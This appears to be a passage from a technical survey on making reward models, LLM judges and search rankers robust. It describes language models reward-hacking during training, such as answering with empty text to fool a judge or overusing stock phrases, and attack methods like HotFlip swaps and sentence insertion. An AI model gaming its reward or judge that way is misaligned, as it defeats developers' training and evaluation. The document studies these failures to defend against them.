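A failed attack shows only that this attacker found no further exploits. As Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge, the method can miss a bad answer if both reward models score it highly. For example, if both had learned from similar human preferences to favour long answers, the attacker would gain nothing by padding an answer.

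### Search guided by the reward model

A reward model can also score a good answer too low, and Adv-RM doesn't look for such mistakes. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) introduced REFORM, which searches for both kinds of error without training an attacker by reinforcement learning.

To find good answers that score low, REFORM uses a language model trained to write good answers. At each step, it takes the five most likely next tokens and picks one that lowers the reward, while a second term helps keep the text fluent. To find bad answers that score high, it uses a language model trained on reversed preferences and picks tokens that raise the reward. The answer is meant to stay good or bad because each token is one of the language model's likely choices. The reward model is only a rough guide in this search because it was trained on complete answers but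 has to score unfinished ones.

Pathmanathan and Huang applied this method to the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranked most confidently, because earlier research suggested that such pairs influence training most. They kept the new answers that the reward model misranked, labelled them correctly and added them to the original data. The training set of Anthropic's helpful and harmless replies grew from 42,537 to 46,790 pairs, and the training set for BeaverTails, a safety dataset, grew from 73,907 to 81,297.

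New reward models trained on the combined data lost little accuracy. It fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on Anthropic's data and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails, or by about three and nine of the 512 test pairs. Further training the existing BeaverTails model on the new pairs alone reduced its accuracy to 51.5%, close to guessing. A developer who patches a reward model this way therefore has to keep the old examples in the training data.

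The robustness test used four changes that the researchers had chosen in advance: padding, capital letters, repetition and misspelling. On average, the retrained models lost less accuracy under these changes than ordinary reward models or models trained with RRM, which used eight times the original data. The exception was capital letters, where the retrained models did slightly worse.

This is evidence that the defence carries over to other attacks, since REFORM was not designed to produce these four changes. But Pathmanathan and Huang did not run their search again on the retrained models. When they trained language models on the new rewards, the answers were slightly less harmful than with the ordinary rewards. They stopped the reinforcement learning early, however, so exploits that take longer to emerge might not have appeared. They don't claim that the models are robust in general, and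 note that perhaps no such search can produce every possible failure.

### Judges that accept empty answers

Some reward models are language models that read a question, a reference answer and a response, and output "yes" or "no" for whether the response is correct. In one training run with Qwen2.5-72B as the reward model, the model being trained stopped solving problems and wrote only a generic introduction of fewer than 30 tokens. The reward model kept marking these responses as correct.

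Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe this failure in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. To test it further, they compiled ten responses with no content, each just a punctuation mark, a blank space or a stock opening phrase, and submitted them as answers to questions from five collections. They then augmented the training data as a defence. They had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled it incorrect. They added these sentences to 160,000 responses that a larger model had already graded, and trained two Qwen models on the combined data with ordinary cross-entropy.

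The table gives the false positive rates for the ten empty responses. "Highest" is the rate for the most successful response on any one collection.

| Judge | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained on the 160,000 graded responses | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained on these and the 20,000 first sentences | 0.1% | 2.9% |

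Ordinary training on graded responses accounted for most of the fall from 12.6% to 0.1%, bringing the average down to 1.1% by itself. The added examples helped mainly on NaturalReasoning, a collection of open-ended questions, where the rate still averaged 5.2% after ordinary training and fell to 0.7% with them. They barely reduced the judge's agreement with human graders, with a kappa of 0.90 compared with 0.91 without them.

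None of the ten test responses was in the training data, but a stock opening phrase closely resembles the first sentence of a solution. The four responses that are only punctuation or blank space are a harder test, because they look nothing like the added examples. On NaturalReasoning, their average false positive rate fell from 6.4% to about 1%, so the defence carried over to a somewhat different kind of empty answer. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) tested the smaller retrained judge on hundreds of other short inputs that were new to it, and found false positive rates that averaged 1.0% on one group and reached 6.7% on another.

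Zhao and colleagues also tried removing the question from the judge's prompt. The false positive rate of Qwen2.5-72B then fell from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on NaturalReasoning. The judge may have been solving the arithmetic problems itself, as GPT-4 did in the medical exam when it worked out a diagnosis and then credited the student with it. Removing the question prevents this, but often makes open-ended answers impossible to mark.

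### Penalties added during training

Many habits that reward models encourage are harder to recognise as bad than the empty answers, which were easy to recognise once somebody looked at them. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, studied replying to a patient as a counsellor and writing short stories, two tasks where answers can't be checked automatically. They trained 35-billion-parameter language models on rewards learned from human preferences, and measured quality separately with a benchmark for each task.

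With the reward model alone, the reward kept rising while benchmark scores rose and then fell. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. By the end of training, nearly all stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

Baldo and colleagues' method, Dynalize, leaves the reward model as it is and corrects the reward while training continues. Every five steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent answers with their scores. It looks for undesirable habits in the answers that scored above average for their prompt, and describes at most one new habit at a time. The habit must appear under at least two prompts, and a second check discards it if an existing penalty already covers it. A smaller model then checks every new answer for all the habits on the list:

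training reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of listed habits in the answer

A reply that scores 1.4 but has two of the habits drops to 0.4 after penalties, so training now favours a reply that scores 0.9 and has none. When a habit no longer appears in any of the sampled replies, its penalty is removed from the list.

The table shows the benchmark scores, from 1 to 6 for counselling and from 0 to 100 for stories. The end scores are averages over the last quarter of training.

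| Training | Counselling, peak | Counselling, end | Stories, peak | Stories, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| With penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Quality still declined a little after its peak, but from a higher level and by much less. GLM 5.2 had listed the habits and also gave these scores, which could have favoured answers that avoided those habits. When two other models scored the counselling conversations, the gaps at the end of training were at least as large.

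Half of the final gain in counselling came from the one criterion, of the benchmark's five, that is closest to what the penalties target: whether replies sound natural and avoid stock phrases. The other four, which include clinical accuracy and ethical conduct, improved by 0.19 to 0.35 points, so the benefit wasn't limited to style.

A penalty can take effect only after a habit has begun to spread. Even with Dynalize, replies beginning with "Okay" became more common until a penalty explicitly covered them. Checking every answer also takes extra computing time. The checking model is itself a text scoring model, so a longer run could in principle produce answers with a listed habit that it misses.

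### Retraining the reward model on the same habits

Baldo and colleagues also used the list of habits and the answers that showed them for data augmentation, to test whether a better-trained counselling reward model would make the penalties unnecessary. For each pair, they chose a reply that had none of the listed habits and scored in the original reward model's top quarter, and labelled it better than a reply to the same prompt that had at least one habit. They added about 15,000 of these pairs to the original 30,000 or so training examples.

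Retraining changed the reward model's accuracy on test pairs from 78.5% to 78.6%. When Baldo and colleagues trained a new language model to maximise its reward, the benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. Adding penalties to the retrained reward model again gave better results than using it alone.

In the run with penalties, GLM 5.2 listed 15 habits. Going by the descriptions Baldo and colleagues give, at least seven of these closely match habits among the 20 it had found with the original reward model, so their claim that the two lists are mostly different is doubtful. The matches include restating the patient's words before asking a question and offering a menu of possible answers. Asking several questions at once appears on both lists under the same title. The retraining therefore seems to have left some old exploits in place as well as allowing new ones.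 The study gives no frequencies for the old habits under the retrained model, so they may have become rarer without disappearing.

One clearly new habit was ending a conversation with a reply of a word or two, without warmth. Many of the original habits were forms of padding, so the replies without them were probably shorter, and the retrained model may have learned to prefer short replies in general. If so, the added examples created a new shortcut, as also happened when BERT apparently learned to treat passive premises as a sign of non-entailment.

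The way the researchers chose the better replies may also have preserved some of the original reward model's biases. These replies had to score highly on that model, and the only habits they had to avoid were those on the list. If the model overrated a habit that GLM 5.2 had missed, that habit could be common among the replies labelled as better.

### Fresh attacks after retraining

Three of the five studies tested the retrained scorer with a new search or training run against it, and the other two relied mainly on attacks fixed in advance.

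| Study | Rounds of retraining | Main test after retraining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amrhein and Sennrich | 1 | New search | Same two weaknesses, partly reduced |
| Bukharin and colleagues | 2 | New attack after each round | No successful attack after the second round |
| Pathmanathan and Huang | 1 | Four preset changes to answers | Smaller average loss of accuracy |
| Zhao and colleagues | 1 | Ten preset empty answers | False positives near zero |
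| Baldo and colleagues | 1 | New training run | Quality fell again, with old and new habits |

The near-zero rate for empty answers is therefore weak evidence about which exploits a language model would find if it trained against the new judge for long enough. Only Bukharin and colleagues retrained a second time, and only they report that a fresh attack stopped working. A second round might have helped the counselling reward model too.

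But the attacks in these two studies looked for different things. Adv-RM searches for answers so bad that a second reward model rates them far below normal. Bukharin and colleagues also trained a language model on the ordinary reward in their simulation, for three times as long as was best for quality. Its answers often had only minor quirks, such as too much formatting, and fewer than 3% counted as successful attacks under the strict definition. Most of the habits in the counselling study are similar quirks. Adv-RM could therefore stop finding terrible answers while a reward model still encouraged many mild faults.

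Mild faults are also harder to correct with labelled pairs. A single reply that begins with "Okay" is fine, so a label that ranks it below another reply for that reason may be false. The opening becomes a fault when most replies share it, which a reward model cannot detect if it scores each reply separately. Baldo and colleagues trained the language model on conversations with up to four of its own replies, so that the reward model had the earlier ones as context. The benchmark score still rose and then fell.

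## Five training methods tested across search and reward models

Most defences are built for one kind of scorer and tested on one kind of attack. Earlier work on defending search models, for example, concentrated on the synonym swap. Tamber and colleagues applied the same five training methods to two kinds of search model and to reward models, then tested each trained model against several attacks, including some its training had not covered. They released the study as a preprint in February 2026 and later presented it at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

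### Earlier defences against synonym swaps

A website owner can move a page up the search results by replacing some of its words with synonyms that the ranker scores higher. *PRADA* (2022) automated this attack on BERT-based rankers while limiting how much the page's meaning could change.

In *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argued that training on attacked pages, the obvious defence, leads to an arms race because a more sophisticated attack may eventually break it. They wanted a guarantee that no combination of synonym swaps could move a page into the top K results.

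CertDR makes many copies of a page, randomly replaces the words in each copy with similar ones, and averages the copies' scores. Swapping one word changes this average little, because the original page and the attacked page produce mostly the same random copies. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and each word has ten possible replacements, eight of which it shares with the attacker's synonym. One swap can raise the average by at most 0.2, and two swaps by at most 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. If the highest average an attacker could reach is still below the score of the page ranked K, the attacked page cannot enter the top K.

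With 20 swaps the limit is 0.99, so the guarantee means almost nothing unless the replacement sets overlap much more than this. Wu, Zhang and colleagues report that CertDR resisted synonym swaps better than the best defences without a guarantee, but they also say that what it can certify could clearly be improved. The guarantee covers only swaps from a fixed list of synonyms, so it doesn't protect against an attacker who inserts a sentence.

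Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models*, changed the loss instead:

loss = λ × ranking loss + (1 − λ) × difference between the clean and attacked rankings

The first term is the usual ranking loss on labelled pages. For the second, a program attacks some of the pages in a list, turns the scores before and after the attack into probabilities, and measures how much the two sets differ. One of the measures tested is the KL divergence, which is zero if the attack changes nothing. If two pages have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 before the attack and 0.5 each after it, the divergence is 0.08. The second term needs no relevance labels, so a developer can also use unlabelled pages.

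The method gave better protection than plain data augmentation or ordinary adversarial training, and it maintained ranking quality. But Liu, Zhang and colleagues used synonym swaps for both training and testing, so it is unclear how the ranker would handle other attacks. *Defense of Adversarial Ranking Attack in Text Retrieval* (2023) took a third approach and tried to detect attacked pages, much as Singla and colleagues did with essays.

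### What counts as a successful attack

Tamber and colleagues chose scoring models partly because they allow a clear test of failure, which is whether a worse text outscores a better one. They tested a retriever, a reranker and a reward model. The retriever, built on BERT, turns the query and each passage into separate vectors and scores the passage by the cosine similarity between them, which is fast enough to search 8.8 million passages. The reranker, built on the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3, reads the query and a passage together and reorders the retriever's top 100. The reward model is built on Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters.

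Three of the attacks edit an irrelevant passage or a rejected answer step by step:

- Simple edits insert, delete or swap characters, and duplicate, delete or swap words.
- HotFlip swaps replace tokens with others that the model's own gradients suggest will raise the score.
- Language-model swaps replace words with ones that ModernBERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, considers likely in the context.

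An attack succeeds when an edited passage ranks first in the search results or an edited answer outscores the answer people chose. For one query, "is caffeine an narcotic", an irrelevant passage about trees reached first place in the retriever's results after 40 HotFlip swaps, 113 language-model swaps or 407 simple edits. The HotFlip version was gibberish, while the language-model version was made of English phrases, some of them about coffee.

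The other two attacks insert text. Query insertion puts the search query into an irrelevant passage, and the attack again succeeds only if that passage ranks first. Sentence insertion puts an unrelated sentence, such as an advertisement for a health product, into a relevant passage or a chosen answer. Sentence insertion succeeds if the score rises at all, so its success rates aren't comparable with those of the other attacks.

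### The five training methods and the penalty

For three of the methods, the training program makes an altered copy of each text in a single step. The copy contains a simple edit, a HotFlip swap or an inserted sentence. It should never score higher than the original, so the loss includes a squared hinge penalty:

w × max(0, s(altered) − s(original))²

Here s is the score and w sets the strength of the penalty. If w is 2, an answer scores 1.2 and an altered copy scores 1.7, the penalty is 2 × 0.5² = 0.5. The penalty is 2 if the copy scores 2.2, and zero if it scores 0.9. The retriever needs far larger weights because cosine similarities differ by tiny amounts. Its weight for simple edits was 65,536 in the medium setting, so a copy that scores only 0.003 higher than the original gives a penalty of 0.59.

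**HotFlip** needs a way to find harmful swaps without trying every token in the vocabulary. It estimates the effect of each swap from the gradient, which gives the rate at which the score changes with each number in a token's vector:

estimated rise = gradient · (new token's vector − old token's vector)

If the gradient is (2, −1) and the new vector differs from the old one by (0.4, −0.2), the estimated rise is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0. One gradient calculation is enough to compare all possible replacements, so the search runs the model only on the most promising ones. The attacker needs a copy of the model to do this, whereas simple edits and language-model swaps require only its scores.

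**PGD** (projected gradient descent) is the worst-case perturbation method. It shifts word vectors slightly to raise the loss. Tamber and colleagues applied it to every token, including those in the query or prompt.

For the two search models, **insertion training** also inserts the query into irrelevant passages. Here the penalty applies only if the irrelevant passage outscores the relevant one, so the inserted query can still raise the score somewhat without a penalty.

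**Paraphrase training** uses the same kind of penalty as the reWordBench study.

A combined version used all the methods except paraphrasing, which had given little protection. It applied PGD to every text and one of the other three alterations, chosen at random for each text, which limited the computation needed. Tamber and colleagues also trained models with each single method at three strengths. Unless stated otherwise, the results below are for the medium strength, which had the lowest loss on ordinary held-out data.

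### Attack budgets

The altered copies used in training differ from the originals by a single step, while the attacker in testing can take up to 512 steps. At each step, the search makes 16 variants of each of the 16 best current versions of the text and scores all 256. The best 16 go on to the next step, and up to eight of these may be carried over from the previous step. A full search therefore scores 131,072 variants of a single text.

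To show why they used such a large search, Tamber and colleagues repeated one test with a search one-sixteenth the size, with 64 candidates per step and up to 128 steps. They attacked an ordinary retriever and one trained on simple edits at high strength.

| Retriever | Success of simple edits, small search | Success of simple edits, large search |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.2% | 99.7% |
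| Trained on simple edits | 9.3% | 78.0% |

The defence seems to reduce the attack's success by 87% with the small search, but the reduction is only 22% with the large one. The defence slowed the attack, and the small search stopped before most attacks on the defended retriever could succeed.

Howe, Mckenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, studied the same question in language models used as classifiers. Giving the attack more computing power steadily raised its success rate against both undefended and adversarially trained models. In every model they studied, attackers gained more from extra computing power than defenders did from using it for adversarial training, although the researchers think larger adversarially trained models might eventually favour the defender.

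Tests can also exaggerate the danger by making attacks easier than they would be in practice. *SentAttack* (2026) points out that some attacks on search models were tested with 100 or 1,000 retrieved results, while systems that pass search results to a language model typically retrieve five to ten. Tamber and colleagues avoid this problem by counting an attack as successful only if its text ranks first. But they attacked the reranker separately, and a real page would also have to get past the retriever.

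How large a search is realistic depends on the attacker. A student with access to a few practice tests can't try 131,072 versions of an answer, so the small search may be the more realistic test for an exam marker. Someone with their own copy of an openly available reranker or reward model can run the large search and submit only the final text.

### Little protection carried over in search models

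The table gives the attack success rates for the reranker.

| Reranker training | Simple edits | HotFlip swaps | Language-model swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2% | 97.9% | 93.8% | 21.1% |
| Simple edits | 75.6% | 95.2% | 90.7% | 23.0% |
| HotFlip | 85.2% | 88.3% | 91.4% | 21.8% |
| PGD | 91.1% | 97.6% | 94.9% | 20.1% |
| Insertion | 96.2% | 100% | 95.9% | 0.20% |
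| Paraphrases | 95.9% | 98.3% | 94.5% | 21.1% |
| Combined | 80.8% | 94.5% | 92.4% | 0.32% |

Insertion training almost eliminated successful sentence insertions and reduced the success rate of query insertion from 3.08% to 0.03%, but edits succeeded slightly more often than before. Training on edits gave no protection against insertion. Even at its highest strength, which lowered the success rate of simple edits to 30.2%, an inserted sentence still raised the score 23.4% of the time, and HotFlip succeeded 92.1% of the time.

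This split makes sense for PGD, which shifts the vectors of words already in the text. An inserted sentence adds new words, and no small shift of the existing vectors has the same effect. Training on HotFlip swaps also gave no protection against inserted sentences, which is harder to explain because the swaps do bring in new tokens. The reranker may have learned to discount local disruptions, such as an odd word in the middle of a sentence, whereas an inserted sentence is usually well formed.

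The near-zero rate for insertion is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the penalty and the test use the same criterion, that the score should not rise. The test sentences were new, but they came from the same sources as the training sentences. A reranker can meet the criterion by giving a relevant passage the same score with and without a fraudulent advertisement, which leaves the advertisement near the top of the results. A one-sided penalty doesn't address this form of overstability.

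The retriever was even harder to defend. HotFlip and language-model swaps succeeded every time after training with each of the five methods and with the combined one. Sentence insertion succeeded 31.2% of the time before training and 10.4% after combined training.

Tamber and colleagues also measured whether more intensive training made a model steadily harder to attack, using the correlation between training strength and the number of steps an attack needed. When the retriever was trained against HotFlip and then attacked with it, the correlation was 0.81, but the average number of steps rose only from 16 without the training to 22 at the highest strength, so the improvement was consistent but very small. Simple-edit training did slightly better against HotFlip, with an average of 24 steps at its highest strength, although it requires no gradients to find the edits.

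### More carried over in reward models

For the reward model, Tamber and colleagues used 100 prompts from RewardBench 2, each with one chosen and three rejected answers. They first removed every prompt on which any of the evaluated models ranked a rejected answer above the chosen one, so all the models started from a correct ranking and the comparison between them is fair. However, the remaining prompts are probably easier than average, with wider score gaps between answers, so attacks might succeed more often or faster on a typical prompt.

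| Reward model training | Simple edits | HotFlip swaps | Language-model swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Simple edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| HotFlip | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| PGD | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% |
| Insertion | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 2.23% |
| Combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

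Training on simple edits or HotFlip swaps protected the reward model against both attacks. Insertion training also helped against simple edits, although it had not done so for the reranker. It lowered their success rate from 93.3% to 85.0% and raised the average number of steps from 98 to 163.

Tamber and colleagues emphasise this result because insertion training carried over to edits better than PGD did, but the size of the gain is less impressive. The weakest PGD setting lowered the success of simple edits to 84.3%, and the weakest paraphrase setting lowered it to 86.3%. Neither method did better at higher strengths. Some of the gain from insertion training may therefore come from adding almost any extra term to the loss, or from chance differences between training runs.

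Combined training was the best all-round defence at medium strength. It cut HotFlip's success rate from 95.3% to 64.7% and raised the average number of steps from 94 to 272, counting each failed attack as 512 steps. The average for successful attacks alone roughly doubled, from about 73 steps to 141.

HotFlip training alone at its highest strength protected better than the medium-strength combination against all three kinds of edit. HotFlip attacks succeeded 42.0% of the time, simple edits 30.3% and language-model swaps 89.7%, and the model lost little ordinary accuracy. A developer worried mainly about edits might get more from strengthening one method than from combining several at medium strength. But this model was more vulnerable to insertion, which succeeded 1.04% of the time, compared with 0.03% for the combination.

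### Swaps that a language model proposes

Language-model swaps succeeded at least 95% of the time against every reward model in the table, and combined training raised the average number of steps only from 49 to 83. None of the five methods trained on these swaps, so they are the closest thing in the study to a held-out attack. They also leave the text more readable than the other two kinds of edit do.

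Some of these successes may not be failures of the reward model, because the test assumes that a rejected answer is still the worse one after dozens or hundreds of edits. That assumption is safe for HotFlip swaps and simple edits, which mostly turn the text into nonsense. But language-model swaps produce meaningful phrases, which can improve the answer. In one published example, the rejected answer gives instructions for a program that generates racial slurs. After 195 swaps in its final steps, it includes a warning that such content is illegal. The answer is still harmful because the first five steps are unchanged, but the warning is some reason to score it higher than before.

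Tamber and colleagues raise a similar doubt about their single-swap test, writing that many of the changes may be valid in context. Human raters could check how many of the edited answers are still worse than the chosen ones, but the study includes no such check.

### Ordinary accuracy, model size and more data

Accuracy on ordinary examples mostly held or rose, whereas several earlier defences had lowered it. Combined training raised the retriever's average score for ordering the top ten search results from 57.0 to 57.7, and the reranker's from 61.5 to 62.4. The reward model's average accuracy on two preference benchmarks fell from 63.3% to 62.9%, but an 8-billion-parameter version improved from 66.9% to 67.8%. The loss on ordinary held-out data also fell for almost every model at medium strength, though Tamber and colleagues had chosen that strength to minimise this loss.

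The one-sided penalty may be part of the reason, because it still lets the model lower a text's score when an edit makes it worse. The paraphrase penalty in the reWordBench study applied in both directions, and accuracy clearly fell, although the two studies used different data and models.

A larger or more accurate model isn't necessarily harder to attack. Tamber and colleagues tested three public Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models. The models' developers had used 26 million preference pairs and, as far as Tamber and colleagues know, no adversarial training.

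| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Simple edits | HotFlip swaps | Language-model swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 86.0% | 86.3% | 95.0% | 0.46% |
| 3 billion parameters | 57.3% | 68.3% | 89.7% | 0.56% |
| 8 billion parameters | 84.0% | 88.0% | 93.7% | 2.01% |

The middle model was the hardest to fool with edits. It resisted them about as well as the reward model with combined training, which has the same Llama base, so a very large preference dataset can apparently protect a model as much as deliberate adversarial training. But developers can't count on this, because the 8-billion-parameter model learned from the same data and was much easier to attack. Howe and colleagues likewise found that larger models aren't consistently more robust without explicit safety training. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026), which studies attacks that don't use ordinary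 language, also concludes from earlier work that high accuracy on familiar data guarantees little about unfamiliar inputs.

### Editing the reward model's last layer

All five methods require a new training run. *HARVE* (2026) instead edits the weights in the head of a finished reward model. It compares good answers with versions that exploit the reward model, finds the directions in which the numbers representing them differ, and removes those directions from the weights. If the weights are (3, 4) and exploits differ from good answers only in the first number, the new weights are (0, 4), so the score no longer depends on the first number.

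HARVE's test set has 1,203 matched pairs of answers covering 13 kinds of reward hacking. The method improved resistance to reward hacking across eight reward models, did better than fine-tuning, and preserved general performance. It needs only a few example pairs, but someone has to collect them, so it starts from known exploits, as adversarial training does. Removing a direction could also discard real evidence of quality if good answers vary along it too.

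### A small gain in language-model training

Tamber and colleagues also tested whether the defended reward models were better for training language models. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on scores from three 8-billion-parameter reward models: one undefended, and two with combined training at medium and high strength. They tried both a weaker and a stronger penalty for moving away from the original language model. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then compared pairs of answers from the resulting models on 1,774 prompts, with each pair shown in both orders.

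With the weaker penalty, the language model trained with the high-strength reward model won 46.5% of comparisons against the one trained with the undefended reward model, lost 42.5% and tied 11.0%. With the stronger penalty, it won 45.8% and lost 38.9%. Counting each tie as half a win, its win rates were 52.0% and 53.5%. Results for the medium-strength reward model were almost the same. All four differences were statistically significant but small, at 0.07 to 0.10 points on a scale from −2 to 2.

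Higher ordinary accuracy doesn't seem to explain the gain. The high-strength reward model was barely more accurate than the undefended one (67.1% against 66.9%), and its loss on held-out data was slightly higher. The language models trained with defended reward models also stayed closer to their starting point. Tamber and colleagues take this as a sign of less reward hacking, which is plausible because the answers also improved. But they didn't track answer quality during training, so the study doesn't show whether quality eventually fell while the reward kept rising, as it did in the counselling experiment by Baldo and colleagues.

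The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, is another weakness because it may be biased, for example towards longer answers, and the reported win rates aren't adjusted for length. Hong and colleagues (2025) provide some independent support in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*. They used a different method, BSR, to make 8-billion-parameter reward models more robust. Training language models with these rewards raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, another automated comparison, by 7%, while the answers became 40% shorter.

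## Why a defence against known shortcuts leaves others open

Most of the defences described so far worked best against the shortcut or attack their developers were targeting, and several did little against anything else. This is partly because a defence against one shortcut leaves the others in the training data.

### A second shortcut in the 100 essays

Suppose the 100 essays from the introduction contain a second shortcut. Rare words appear in 80% of the good essays and 20% of the bad ones, whatever their length. The rule "rare words mean good" is then right for 80 essays (the 40 good ones with rare words and the 40 bad ones without).

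Padding a bad essay with ordinary words makes it longer but adds no rare words. So 40 of the 50 padded copies still fit the rule that good essays contain rare words and bad ones don't, and the rule is now right for 120 of 150 essays. Reweighting by length doesn't weaken the rule either, because the rule is right for 80% of the essays in each combination of length and grade.

| Training set | "Long means good" is right for | "Rare words mean good" is right for |
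|---|---|---|
| Original essays | 90% | 80% |
| With padded copies of the bad essays | 60% | 80% |
| Reweighted by length | 50% | 80% |

Reweighting even increases the benefit of learning the second rule. In the original set, a model that already uses length can reduce its average cross-entropy only from 0.325 to 0.252 by also using rare words. In the reweighted set, length is useless, and rare words alone reduce the average cross-entropy from 0.693 to 0.500, a reduction more than two and a half times as large.

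*Reward Bias Substitution* seems to show this in a language model. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on a reward model's scores and subtracted 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens in an answer. The answers became shorter but more confident, and accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty must have caused the change. The researchers think training shifted from exploiting length to exploiting confidence. A simpler explanation is that hedging takes words, so a model that has to be brief drops the hedges first.

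The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) cites a finding by Li and colleagues that reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut increased its reliance on others. The method in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), which corrects for several shortcuts, improved accuracy on pairs where length, word overlap or exclamation marks pointed to the wrong answer, but reduced it on pairs where the number of paragraphs did. The researchers suspect that the corrections interfered with one another.

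The obvious response is to correct many shortcuts together. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes a reward model trained on a pool of counterfactual pairs for length, jargon and vagueness. Its measured preference for all three features moved closer to the human level. The preference for length fell from 60.1% to 45.2% (33.7% for humans) and the preference for jargon fell from 47.5% to about 23% (20.9% for humans), while accuracy on RewardBench fell by only about 0.9%. *CoBA* (2025) applies a similar idea to text classifiers. Joint correction therefore works for at least a few shortcuts, but the developers still had to choose them. A weak model such as TinyBERT might find others, but only if the data contains enough examples where those shortcuts fail.

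### Edited training data and the features that nobody edited

Counterfactual pairs can also make a model ignore evidence it should use. This problem emerged during a dispute over whether such pairs help at all.

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) had crowdworkers rewrite 2,440 film reviews, changing only what was needed to turn a positive review negative or the reverse. A typical edit changed a rating from 3 stars to 8. A small neural network trained on the original reviews correctly classified 79.3% of the original test reviews and 55.7% of the rewritten ones. After training on both kinds, it correctly classified 81.7% and 92.0%. Kaushik and colleagues also collected edited entailment pairs based on the SNLI dataset, and BERT improved in much the same way.

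However, the rewritten test reviews came from the same procedure as the rewritten training reviews. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa, a more thoroughly pre-trained relative of BERT, on the edited entailment pairs and tested it on MNLI, which has more varied texts. RoBERTa did no better after training on 8,300 pairs, most of them edited, than after training on 8,300 ordinary pairs. When a harmless phrase containing "not" was added to the test sentences, it did worse with the edited data than with just the 1,700 original pairs that the workers had started from. Minimal edits also reuse most of the original text, and the edited set had only about 70% as many different four-word sequences as the ordinary set.

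Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explained the mixed results with a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Some features are real signs of the label and others are shortcuts. An ideal edit reverses the label, changes every real feature to match and leaves the shortcuts alone. Each shortcut value then appears equally often with both labels, so the shortcut no longer predicts the label and gets a weight of zero.

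The same thing happens to any real feature that the edit leaves unchanged. If an editor turns good essays into bad ones by muddling the argument but keeping the evidence, the same evidence appears in an essay labelled good and in one labelled bad. If every edit does this, the model learns to ignore evidence along with length.

Joshi and He then asked when partial edits are worse than no edits. They measured error as the average squared difference from the predictions of a model that uses all the real features and no shortcuts, on data where the shortcuts have become random. If the real features and the shortcuts are equally informative in training, and the edits cover a share *a* of the real signal, the errors are:

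without edits: 1/6

with partial edits: (1 − a) / (2 × (1 + a))

Edits that cover a quarter of the signal give an error of 0.30, compared with 0.17 for no edits. Joshi and He state that partial edits do worse than no edits whenever *a* is below about 0.77. Solving the model as they define it gives a threshold of 0.5, but either way the edits have to cover a large part of the signal.

They tested the idea on RoBERTa using the edited entailment pairs, which they sorted by type of edit. They trained each model on either 700 original pairs and 700 edits of a single type, or 1,400 ordinary pairs. The table shows percentage accuracy on test pairs with each type of edit.

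| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Number changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word replaced | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Words inserted | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase replaced | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on insertions helped with insertions and deletions but made the model worse at every other type of edit, especially changes of negation. Training on phrase replacements did less harm, probably because they cover a wider range of changes. Training on narrow edits doesn't always hurt. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, training with word replacements beat training on ordinary data on all four unseen types of edit, by 2 to 12 points. Only 683 of the 9,427 training questions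 were part of the edited data, so the model could still learn the other features from the rest.

Crowdworkers' habits can strengthen existing shortcuts too. Workers often created contradictions by adding a negation, so "not" became an even better predictor of contradiction. On negated sentences that were not contradictions, accuracy was 55.7% after training on the edited pairs and 63.3% after training on ordinary ones.

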